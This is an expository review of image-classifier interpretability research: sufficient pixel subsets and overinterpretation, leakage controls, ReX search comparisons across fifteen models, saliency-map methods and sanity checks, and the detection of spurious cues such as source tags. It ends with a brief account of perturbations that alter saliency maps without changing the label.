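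The pattern is even clearer on test images with added noise, blur and other distortions. ResNet20 classifies 69.44% of these correctly when given the whole image, and 75.14% when given only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 chose. ResNet18's accuracy falls from 75.08% on whole images to 70.56% on the 5% that ResNet20 chose. Discarding 95% of a distorted image is unlikely to make the object easier to recognise, so ResNet20's gain of almost six points suggests that the choice of pixels carries information about the more accurate ResNet18's prediction.

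This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. New networks trained on pixel subsets selected using VGG16 did slightly worse than VGG16 itself, so if they were recovering its predictions, they sometimes got them wrong. A more accurate network might also select pixels that are more informative in their own right, which could help a new network of any architecture. The results also don't show whether the pixels' positions or their colours give away the prediction. A search that favours "ship" may keep blue pixels and one that favours "dog" may keep brown ones, so the colours alone could be enough. Comparing mistakes would help. If a ResNet20 trained on a ResNet18's pixel subsets gives the same wrong answers as that ResNet18, it is probably repeating them, but Carter and colleagues don't report this comparison.

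### What random pixels achieve on ImageNet

Randomly chosen pixels can't leak anything through their positions, because the choice doesn't depend on the image. They therefore show how much a network can learn from colours alone. On ImageNet, that is a great deal:

| Training and test images | First guess right | Right label among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, selected 10% | 71.37% | 83.73% |
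| Inception v3, random 10% | 64.53% | 85.36% |
| ResNet50, selected 10% | 65.71% | 80.45% |
| ResNet50, random 10% | 55.70% | 79.06% |

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported a similar result. Its ResNet-50 networks reached 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels, compared with 76.68% on the original images. Scattered pixels are informative because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that a network retrained on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, still reached 62% accuracy when a random 90% of the pixels were masked, but only 5% when the mask was a single rectangle covering 90% of the picture.

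This result weakens the leakage objection on ImageNet, because most of the accuracy there doesn't depend on the choice of pixels encoding the label. But it also makes the original finding less remarkable. A tenth of an Inception v3 image has about as many pixels as a 95 by 95 thumbnail, and a random tenth includes pixels from both the object and its surroundings. A network that classifies these pixels correctly may well be recognising a coarse version of the object. Carter and colleagues describe the selected ImageNet subsets as indiscernible to people, but they tested people only on CIFAR-10.

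The five-guess scores suggest that the choice of pixels gives away information about the label. Inception v3 networks trained on selected pixels got the class right on the first guess more often than those trained on random pixels, but included it in their five guesses less often. When their first guess was wrong, the right label was among the other four 43% of the time, compared with 59% for random pixels. You would expect this if the selected pixels mainly convey the original network's first choice. For ResNet50, the selected pixels did better on both measures, but after a wrong first guess, the right label was still among the other four less often than with random pixels (43% compared with 53%).

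On CIFAR-10, random pixels leave a gap of about 40 points to explain, and better colours, leaked guesses or both could account for it.

### Networks that never trained on masks

Leakage alone does not easily explain why the original networks responded to the remnants. They trained only on whole images, so they had no opportunity to learn a code linking the choice of pixels to the label. Yet they classified their own remnants almost as accurately as the whole images, and with slightly more confidence.

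Retraining a network on masked images makes them familiar, but it also lets the network learn to infer the label from the choice of pixels. Skipping retraining prevents this but leaves the masked images out-of-distribution, so the network may respond to them in ways that have little to do with how it classifies photographs. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) treats these as two separate problems that a method has to solve together. Hooker and colleagues found that the same random masking left retrained networks with 63.53% accuracy and a network without retraining with 0.5%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of information.

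Networks can also respond to the mask itself, even if they never trained on masked images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many pictures with half the patches gone, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of a picture missing, most of the network's answers had little to do with the original content. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a mask cut to the shape of an object, such as a pair of sunglasses, helps a network name the object it hides.

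The CIFAR-10 networks seem to have a default response of this kind to scattered dots on a plain background. On CIFAR-10.1, where every class is equally common, ResNet20 networks trained on whole images got exactly 10.00% of the random remnants right, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over five networks. Each network probably gave the same answer to every image, which would produce that score.

The second weakness of the reply is that backward selection chooses which pixels to mask so as to keep the network's confidence high. Among the 10^87 possible sets of remaining pixels, some may produce the desired answer because of a quirk in how the network responds to unfamiliar input, and the search is well suited to finding them. It can't recolor pixels freely, as someone making an adversarial example can, but it can create edges and dots by masking some pixels and leaving others.

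Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that such quirks arise because a network can't learn how to respond to inputs that never occur in training. Its response to them therefore depends heavily on accidents such as the random seed. The paper's experiments used text, but the argument fits the finding that a ResNet18's remnants mostly fail on a second ResNet18 trained with a different seed.

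Together, the two weaknesses could produce both main CIFAR-10 results even if the 51 selected pixels held no more natural information about the class than 51 random ones. The search could find arrangements of pixels that trigger the original network's quirks, and new networks could then learn which arrangements go with which class. No experiment shows that this happened, but the published results don't rule it out.

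Researchers could test the reply by training networks on masked images before the search begins. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on ordinary examples together with copies in which most of the words were randomly masked, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Jain and colleagues found that similar training made a ResNet-50's predictions much steadier when patches were missing. They also showed that a vision transformer needs no filler colour, because it can leave patches out. If a search still found tiny, unreadable pixel subsets for networks trained this way, unfamiliar input would be a much less plausible explanation.

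### The missing control

Several findings hold whether or not the choice of pixels gives away the label. The original networks assign at least 99% confidence to image remnants that people can barely recognise. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a single trained network, replacing the pixels clearly caused the output to change, though it is uncertain what this reveals about the network's ordinary decisions. The random-pixel results also stand, because the positions of randomly chosen pixels carry no information about the label.

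The objection casts doubt on the claim that the selected pixels are "valid statistical signals" in the dataset that by themselves support about 95% accuracy. The most direct test would be to train a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did for saliency methods. Each image would be black with about 51 white dots marking the selected pixels. If the classifier scored near 10%, the positions would carry no information about the label, and the objection would largely fail. If it scored near 95%, the colours would be unnecessary, and the retraining experiment would provide little evidence about what the pixels contain. A score in between would show how much the positions could contribute.

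Carter and colleagues don't report such a test, and nobody else seems to have published one for these subsets. Running one would take a modest amount of computing. At the original search's speed, one graphics processor could recompute the masks for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images in 500 to 1,000 hours, and the work is easy to divide among several.

A second control would need even less work, because Carter and colleagues have already trained suitable networks. These networks were trained on a random 5% of pixels, so they had no code to learn and could serve the same purpose as EVAL-X. The published tables give their accuracy on random remnants and on whole images, but not on the selected remnants. High accuracy on the selected remnants would mean that the selected colours are informative without any code. It wouldn't rule out a biased choice of colours, such as keeping only the blue pixels of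 an image that the original network took for a ship.

A test that hid the mask would be harder to interpret. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) prevents leakage by replacing hidden features with random values from other examples, so that a network can't easily distinguish them from real values. With 95% of the pixels replaced, the random values would probably obscure the real colours too. Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels is less disruptive, but Song and colleagues found that it doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Blurring a saliency map can't add any information about the network, yet their blurred maps scored better than the originals in 154 of 162 comparisons using the method that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce leakage.

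## How the results depend on the search method and the model

The subset of pixels that a search returns depends on both the search program and the network. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX, the region-based search, on 15 ImageNet models and 1,000 pictures. Their results conflict with those of Carter and colleagues on how large the sufficient subsets are, where they lie, and whether they grow or shrink when the network is wrong.

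### What "minimal" means

Both studies tested Inception v3. With the gradient-based search, Carter and colleagues found that 9.1% of a picture, or about 8,200 pixels, was enough on average for 90% confidence. With ReX, the network needed 23.9%, or about 21,400 pixels, to keep its top class. The ReX figure is larger even though its test is easier to pass. A class with 90% confidence is always the top class, so any subset that passes the first test also passes the second.

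Some of the gap could come from which pictures each group measured. Carter and colleagues measured only the 23,080 validation pictures that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, while Kelly, Chanchal and Blake included pictures that it classified uncertainly or wrongly. Including the wrong answers made little difference, though, since ReX's subsets still averaged 23.1% on the pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly. The two groups also took the network from different software libraries, so its trained weights may have differed.

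The search method is a more likely cause. The gradient-based program can keep scattered pixels from anywhere in the picture. ReX ranks whole rectangles, so its subsets tend to be patches that include pixels contributing little to the classification.

Both groups call their subsets minimal, although Kelly, Chanchal and Blake acknowledge that theirs are only approximately so. By minimal, they mean that the program stopped adding pixels once the subset passed the test. It would have stopped sooner if it had added the pixels in a better order. Both 9.1% and 23.9% are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient subset, which could be much smaller.

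Chockler and colleagues found that the share of a picture needed to recover a network's top class varied twentyfold with the order in which pixels were added. They used nine programs to rank the pixels in the same ImageNet pictures for the same ResNet50, then added pixels in each order until the top class returned. This took 3.3% of the picture on average with ReX and 4.9% with Grad-CAM, which estimates importance from the network's last convolutional layer. It took 66.9% with KernelSHAP, which estimates how much each part contributes to the score.

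Even when an explanation is mathematically verified, its size depends on the method used to find it. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes improvements to a program that produces verified explanations, which made the explanations 38% smaller on a dataset of traffic signs.

The size of the subset also depends on the test. Across three networks, Kelly and Chockler found that ReX needed about 4% of the picture to restore the top class, but about 53% when the subset also had to be necessary for the decision and match the original confidence. The mix of pictures also has a large effect. Carter and colleagues' average subset for Inception v3 ranged from 1.1% of the picture for bearskins, the tall fur hats, to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

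### Borders or objects

Carter and colleagues mapped the sufficient pixels in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found them concentrated along the borders. The object is usually near the centre, so they concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. By contrast, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake say that ReX's subsets almost always fall inside or overlap an outline that a person has drawn around the object. They cite earlier work for this, including a study of medical images, and didn't measure it on their own 1,000 pictures. *3D ReX* (2025) also mentions a close match between ReX's subsets and human outlines, but on brain scans with tumours, so the result may not apply to photographs.

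A subset counts as overlapping the object even if they share only one pixel, so overlap is an easy test to pass. Chockler and colleagues also measured how much of each ReX subset lay inside the object, using VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The average was 64% for ResNet50, 63% for a ConvNeXt and 55% for a vision transformer. KernelSHAP's subsets covered 77% of the picture, and only 16% of their pixels were inside the object, so the objects probably filled about a sixth of a typical picture. The share of object pixels is therefore much higher in ReX's subsets than in the picture as a whole, but more than a third of the subsets' pixels are background.

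Carter and colleagues' own control experiments give reason to doubt the border result. CIFAR-10 images are small enough for the exact search, so the researchers could compare it with the gradient-based search. The gradient-based search produced subsets concentrated at the edges, while the exact search generally did not. In this test the gradient-based search masked one pixel at a time, so masking in blocks of 100 pixels does not explain the concentration at the edges.

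The exact search produced one border pattern, along the bottom edge for ResNet20, which Carter and colleagues traced to ties. When masking any of several pixels leaves the same confidence, the program picks one by a fixed rule, and a rule that depends on position can leave the last pixels in one part of the picture. The researchers broke the ties at random by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs. On a sample of 1,000 images, the remaining pixels then lay closer to the centre.

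Carter and colleagues don't explain why the gradient-based search favours the edges of the image. One possibility is that the network's filters cover a pixel at the edge in fewer positions than a pixel in the middle, so its gradient is usually smaller. The search masks the pixels with the highest gradients first, so pixels with gradients near zero could stay unmasked until late in the search without being important.

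The program checks that every subset it reports is enough for the decision, which is the argument for calling the maps accurate. But a photograph can have one sufficient subset on the border and another on the object, and the search determines which one the researcher sees. The exact search is too slow for ImageNet photographs, so nobody seems to have checked whether it also favours the borders there.

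ReX probably has the opposite bias, because it can miss pixels scattered around the border and find a compact object instead. The search method biases both maps of where the network gets its evidence, but ReX's results do show that the object often contains much of a sufficient subset.

### When the network is wrong

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This held for all three architectures, at every confidence threshold they tried, and on distorted images. They found it striking because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so reaching the threshold should normally take more pixels. They suggest that reliance on small, meaningless subsets may cause some of the errors.

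Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite on ImageNet. They could check the answers for 500 of their 1,000 pictures, and all 15 models had larger subsets on average for the pictures they got wrong. The difference ranged from 1.1 percentage points for one vision transformer to 5.1 for one ResNet152. Pooling the models would have exaggerated the difference, because the Inception models make more errors and also have the largest subsets. After controlling for the model, the researchers estimated the increase at 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.4. On 50 pictures from Caltech-256, another collection of photographs, the increase was 3.3 points.

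The threshold may explain much of this conflict. Carter and colleagues could include an image only if the network's confidence reached the threshold, so at a threshold of 99% they studied only errors the network made with near certainty. A few misleading pixels might well be enough to produce such an error. ReX has no threshold, so Kelly, Chanchal and Blake also included errors in which the top class was only slightly ahead. Masking part of such an image can easily change the top class, and ReX then has to restore more pixels to recover the original answer.

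Differences between the datasets could have the same effect. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to one another. For one picture labelled "home theater", two ConvNeXt models predicted "television" and an EVA model, a large vision transformer, predicted the official label. The subsets for the EVA model and one of the ConvNeXt models were very similar, although one prediction counted as correct and the other as an error. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake also point out that some ImageNet labels are wrong, which makes the comparison even less clear.

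The baseline is a less likely reason, because both programs fill masked pixels with roughly the average colour. The same baseline can still affect networks differently, and *3D ReX* notes that the right baseline is "open to debate" and often depends on the dataset, task and model. The search methods differ much more, since the CIFAR-10 subsets are scattered dots and ReX's are mostly patches.

Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily by running ReX only on confident errors, or by using the gradient-based search to compare right and wrong answers on ImageNet. Carter and colleagues report that comparison only for CIFAR-10 and its distorted version.

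Until someone does this, subset size is a poor warning sign for individual decisions. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake propose comparing the size of a new subset with the sizes from earlier right and wrong answers. An increase of 2.6 points is small for that purpose, because in Chockler and colleagues' tests of ReX on ResNet50, subset size had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between ImageNet pictures, about as large as the average subset. Wu and colleagues report that the size of their verified explanations does help to detect wrong answers, so the idea may work with some methods. But a user who learned from the CIFAR-10 results to distrust small subsets would tend to distrust the correct answers when using ReX.

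### Fifteen models compared

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake tested three models from each of five families, using the same settings and random seed for every search. On the 500 labelled pictures, the averages were:

| Family | Share of image in subset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
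| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, had an average subset of 5.4%. The differences between model families were far too large to be due to chance, but the three Inception models did not differ significantly from one another.

The subsets also lay in different places. The researchers took the most accurate model from each family and measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number in both subsets. It is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with no shared pixels. The highest average was 0.304, between ConvNeXt and ViT, and the lowest was 0.141, between EVA Giant and Inception V4. For a photograph of a seashell, ResNet152's subset was in a completely different part of the picture from another model's. For a pinwheel, only two of the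 five models' subsets shared any pixels.

Some of this disagreement comes from the subsets' different sizes. If EVA Giant's subset lay entirely inside Inception V4's, which is about four times as large, the coefficient would still be only about 0.38. The 0.287 between EVA Giant and ConvNeXt is better evidence of disagreement, because their subsets are similar in size and could have scored close to 1. Even so, a small change in the ranking can make ReX return a different sufficient subset. The study doesn't report how much the subsets would vary if ReX analysed the same model again with a different seed. That figure would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

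The ranking of the families varies between studies too. In the experiments by Chockler and colleagues, ReX's subsets were much smaller for ResNet50, averaging 3.3%, than for a vision transformer, averaging 16.9%. The two studies used different versions of both families. The search method can also create a difference between models. With Grad-CAM's ranking, Kelly and Chockler needed about 2,600 pixels for ResNet50 and about 30,500 for Swin, another transformer. With ReX, they needed few pixels for both networks.

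### Narrow focus or tolerance of masking

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake describe the large models as "myopic" and suggest that their very small subsets may indicate overfitting. They think this raises questions about using such models in healthcare or autonomous navigation. Their table is hard to reconcile with overfitting in the usual sense, because the ConvNeXt and EVA models were among the most accurate on pictures not used in training. A narrow focus is more plausible. For example, the five best models all classified a photograph of a grey fox as a hyena, and the subsets left out the black-tipped tail, which a person would use to tell the animals apart.

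Another explanation is that these models handle masked pictures better. ReX finds a small subset only if the network still gives the right class when most of the picture is blank. A network that handles blank areas poorly will need more of the picture, even if it uses the same features as other networks in ordinary photographs. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake write that subset size seems to indicate how robust a model is to the kind of out-of-distribution image that ReX creates, and that Inception models are less able to handle such images.

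Other experiments support this explanation. Jain and colleagues, who showed that a ResNet-50 can mistake a masked flatworm for a crossword puzzle, found the same problem in Inception v3 and VGG-16. Filling the gaps with the average colour instead of black didn't solve it. A small vision transformer's predictions were much more stable, especially when the researchers removed the masked patches from its input. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more examples of masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not. ReX fills the gaps instead of removing them, but Jain and colleagues found that their transformer was also more stable than the ResNet when the gaps were filled.

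The two families with the smallest subsets, ConvNeXt V2 and EVA, were also trained on pictures with missing pixels. Developers first train ConvNeXt V2 to reconstruct pictures with some patches hidden. *Masked Image Modeling as a Framework for Self-Supervised Learning across Eye Movements* (2024) hides 60% of the patches when it trains a small version, following the original recommendation. The title of EVA's paper calls its method "masked visual representation learning". This training might help explain why these models can recognise an object from a twentieth of the picture, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because they also differ from the Inception models in size, age and training data.

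A classifier can both tolerate masking and overinterpret, and subset size alone can't distinguish the two. A subset covering 5% of a photograph might show an animal's face, which would be a good reason for the answer, or a patch of grass. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake did not ask people to name the objects from the subsets. They also set no minimum confidence, so some subsets may have restored the right class with very little confidence, as happened with the washbasin. When Carter and colleagues relate subset size to accuracy, they draw no conclusions about how their three architectures compare, because 99% confidence may not mean the same thing in different uncalibrated networks. They do use subset size to judge whether a remedy reduces overinterpretation.

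A fairer comparison would first train every model on masked images in the same way. If Inception v3's subsets then shrank to about the size of EVA Giant's, most of the original difference would reflect tolerance of masking. If a large gap remained, there would be stronger evidence that the large models focus on fewer pixels, and people could then judge whether those pixels mean anything.

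## What saliency maps show and what they miss

Searching for sufficient pixels is slow, and the result depends heavily on the search program. Researchers more often use saliency maps, which score every pixel by its estimated influence on the classifier's output. A heat map of the scores, laid over the photograph, shows at a glance whether the high scores fall on the animal or on the grass.

### How to compute a map

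Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, given the image x. The simplest map is the input gradient:

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

This is the slope of the score as pixel i changes very slightly. Many maps show the size of each slope but not its sign.

The slope can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if x fell to 0.

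Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, to the actual image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the input's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With many pixels, the scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

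If a saliency method multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from a baseline image, x_i − x′_i, and the baseline is black, then black pixels always score zero, however much the network relies on them. Such a map could largely miss a dermatologist's black pen marks.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites later proofs that reach the same method from other starting points, but notes that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that the scores are the right ones for finding a fault.

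Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces a stack of small grids A¹, A² and so on, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, then combines the grids:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k)

Z is the number of cells in a grid, so w_k is the average slope of the class score with respect to grid k. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the regions that support the class. In VGG-16 the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to about 16 by 16 pixels, and the finished map always consists of smooth patches.

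Several variations are meant to produce clearer maps. SmoothGrad averages the map over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

### Influence and sufficiency

A saliency map gives each pixel one number, but whether a set of pixels is enough for a decision depends on how they work together. Two tiny networks with two inputs illustrate the difference. In both, the inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0:

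| Network | Output with both inputs | Output with one input | Gradient for each input | Integrated Gradients for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The upper network needs only one of the two inputs, while the lower network needs both. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for both networks. The plain gradient distinguishes them, but it gives a score of zero to inputs that are each sufficient alone.

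Carter and colleagues report that their gradient-based search often masked the most salient pixels of a photograph first, and that the remaining pixels were enough for Inception v3 to stay confident. The photographs were a sample of ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly and confidently. Carter and colleagues call the result surprising, but they show only example pictures and give no count. They also don't explain how they measured saliency. Elsewhere in the paper, "salient" describes features that mean something to people, so here it may just mean pixels on the object.

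If they mean pixels with high scores on a gradient map, the result is partly built into the search. The search begins with the pixels whose masking should raise the confidence most. Those pixels have steep slopes, so a map that ignores the sign of the slope also gives them high scores.

Some saliency maps are a reasonable guide to which pixels are sufficient for a classifier's prediction. When Chockler and colleagues compared pixel rankings, Grad-CAM's ranking recovered the top class from far fewer pixels than KernelSHAP's did.

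### Visible cues that maps have exposed

The best-known success of saliency maps is the discovery of previously unnoticed source tags in horse photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the classifier and divides it among the inputs at each layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For some horse pictures, the high scores were in the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag.

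The researchers then edited images to test whether the classifier relied on the tag, as the map suggested. Removing the tag considerably weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map, but the researchers would not have known what to edit without it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote SpRAy, a program that sorts heat maps into groups, so that people can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. With it, they found a fault in the convolutional network that had used the right parts of the horse. To make the pictures square, the researchers had added padding at the edges, which in airplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding to recognise airplanes, and its output changed markedly when they padded the pictures differently.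 They had missed this when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Two groups have searched for such cues across ImageNet. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because the units in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. The study covered 232 classes and took the five units that contributed most to each, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, heat maps of where it responded, and altered versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever it responded to. The workers then decided whether the unit was responding to part of the object, a separate object or the background.

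The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and these affected 93 of the classes. One example was fingers for the class "band aid". The share of affected classes may not be typical of ImageNet, since Singla and Feizi chose classes on which networks did unusually well or badly. A later extension of their work found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

Singla and Feizi also used the units' heat maps to mark core and spurious regions in 52,521 images. Adding noise to the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as adding it to the core regions. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise in a spurious region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in a core region lowered it by less than 5%.

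Noise shows that a cue contributes to the answer, but not that it can produce the answer without the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues that can. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of data varies, to divide each class score into separate contributions. For each of the ten most promising contributions per class, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase that contribution. A researcher marked the contribution as spurious if three conditions held:

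- The generated image mainly showed something other than the class object.
- The same thing appeared in the five training pictures with the largest contribution.
- Grad-CAM mostly highlighted areas off the object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car". They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" class. The researchers assembled 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and measured how well networks distinguished them from real examples of the class. A network that ignored the cues should have an AUC close to 1. The average AUC was 0.630 for the network used in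 the search, 0.803 for a large ConvNeXt and 0.943 for the same architecture trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so the dataset shows that these errors happen but not how often a randomly chosen photograph of a bird feeder would cause one.

Both searches depend on people recognising the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial examples because, they write, an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. A cue that looked like noise would also have failed their first condition. Their method is therefore good at finding cues like bird feeders, but it can't find the scattered dots that Carter and colleagues describe.

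### Maps that barely depend on the network

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with two tests. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the maps at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them. It got over 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than chance on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

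When the classifier's weights were random, maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and needs no training.

With Integrated Gradients, the signed scores lost their correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map always retains some of the picture. A viewer could mistake the outline for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

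*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these sanity checks depend on the images used. It tested images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network, so it passed the check. In a typical ImageNet picture with one large object, an edge detector and a good explanation may mark the same place.

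Passing the weight test shows only that a saliency map depends on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to make the role of each image patch visible. Randomising all of HiT's blocks changed its maps greatly. This rules out the edge-detector problem for HiT, but its maps could still point to the wrong cue.

### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

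To test whether saliency maps point to the right cue, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks by adding a cue to training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as reliant if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes changed its answer to the class trained with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

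They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the scores for pictures with the tag, first for the reliant network and then for the normal one:

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
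| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it. The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to produce high scores. A bright tag on a map is therefore a reason to test the network, but not enough to reject it.

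A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. On those pictures, maps from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the reliance. The lower scores don't fit this conclusion well, because Adebayo and colleagues count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But someone checking a network rarely has a normal one to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even on pictures that contained it.

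The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a network that relied on such cues was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. A normal network's median was 4 with either, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty network, but not enough for people to reject it. A warning didn't lower the rating with SmoothGrad. The median fell to 2 only for people using TCAV, a method that measures how much a network relies on concepts the user names in advance.

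*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful reply in its subtitle, that some explanations "may be effective" for this task. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods. In one popular approach, which retrains networks on masked images, the mask itself can reveal the label.

The horse tag shows that, under favourable conditions, saliency maps can reveal a cue nobody suspected. The tag was visible, always looked much the same, and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked at enough maps was likely to find it. A rare tag or a slight blur would be much easier to miss.

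### Changing the map but not the prediction

An attacker can also change a saliency map without changing the classifier's label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet pictures that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. Their program calculated how each pixel affected the map, changed the picture slightly in the direction that altered the map most, and repeated this up to 300 times. It kept only versions that still got the original label. The changes were too small to see, but in a photograph of a truck they moved the high scores to a cloud above it.

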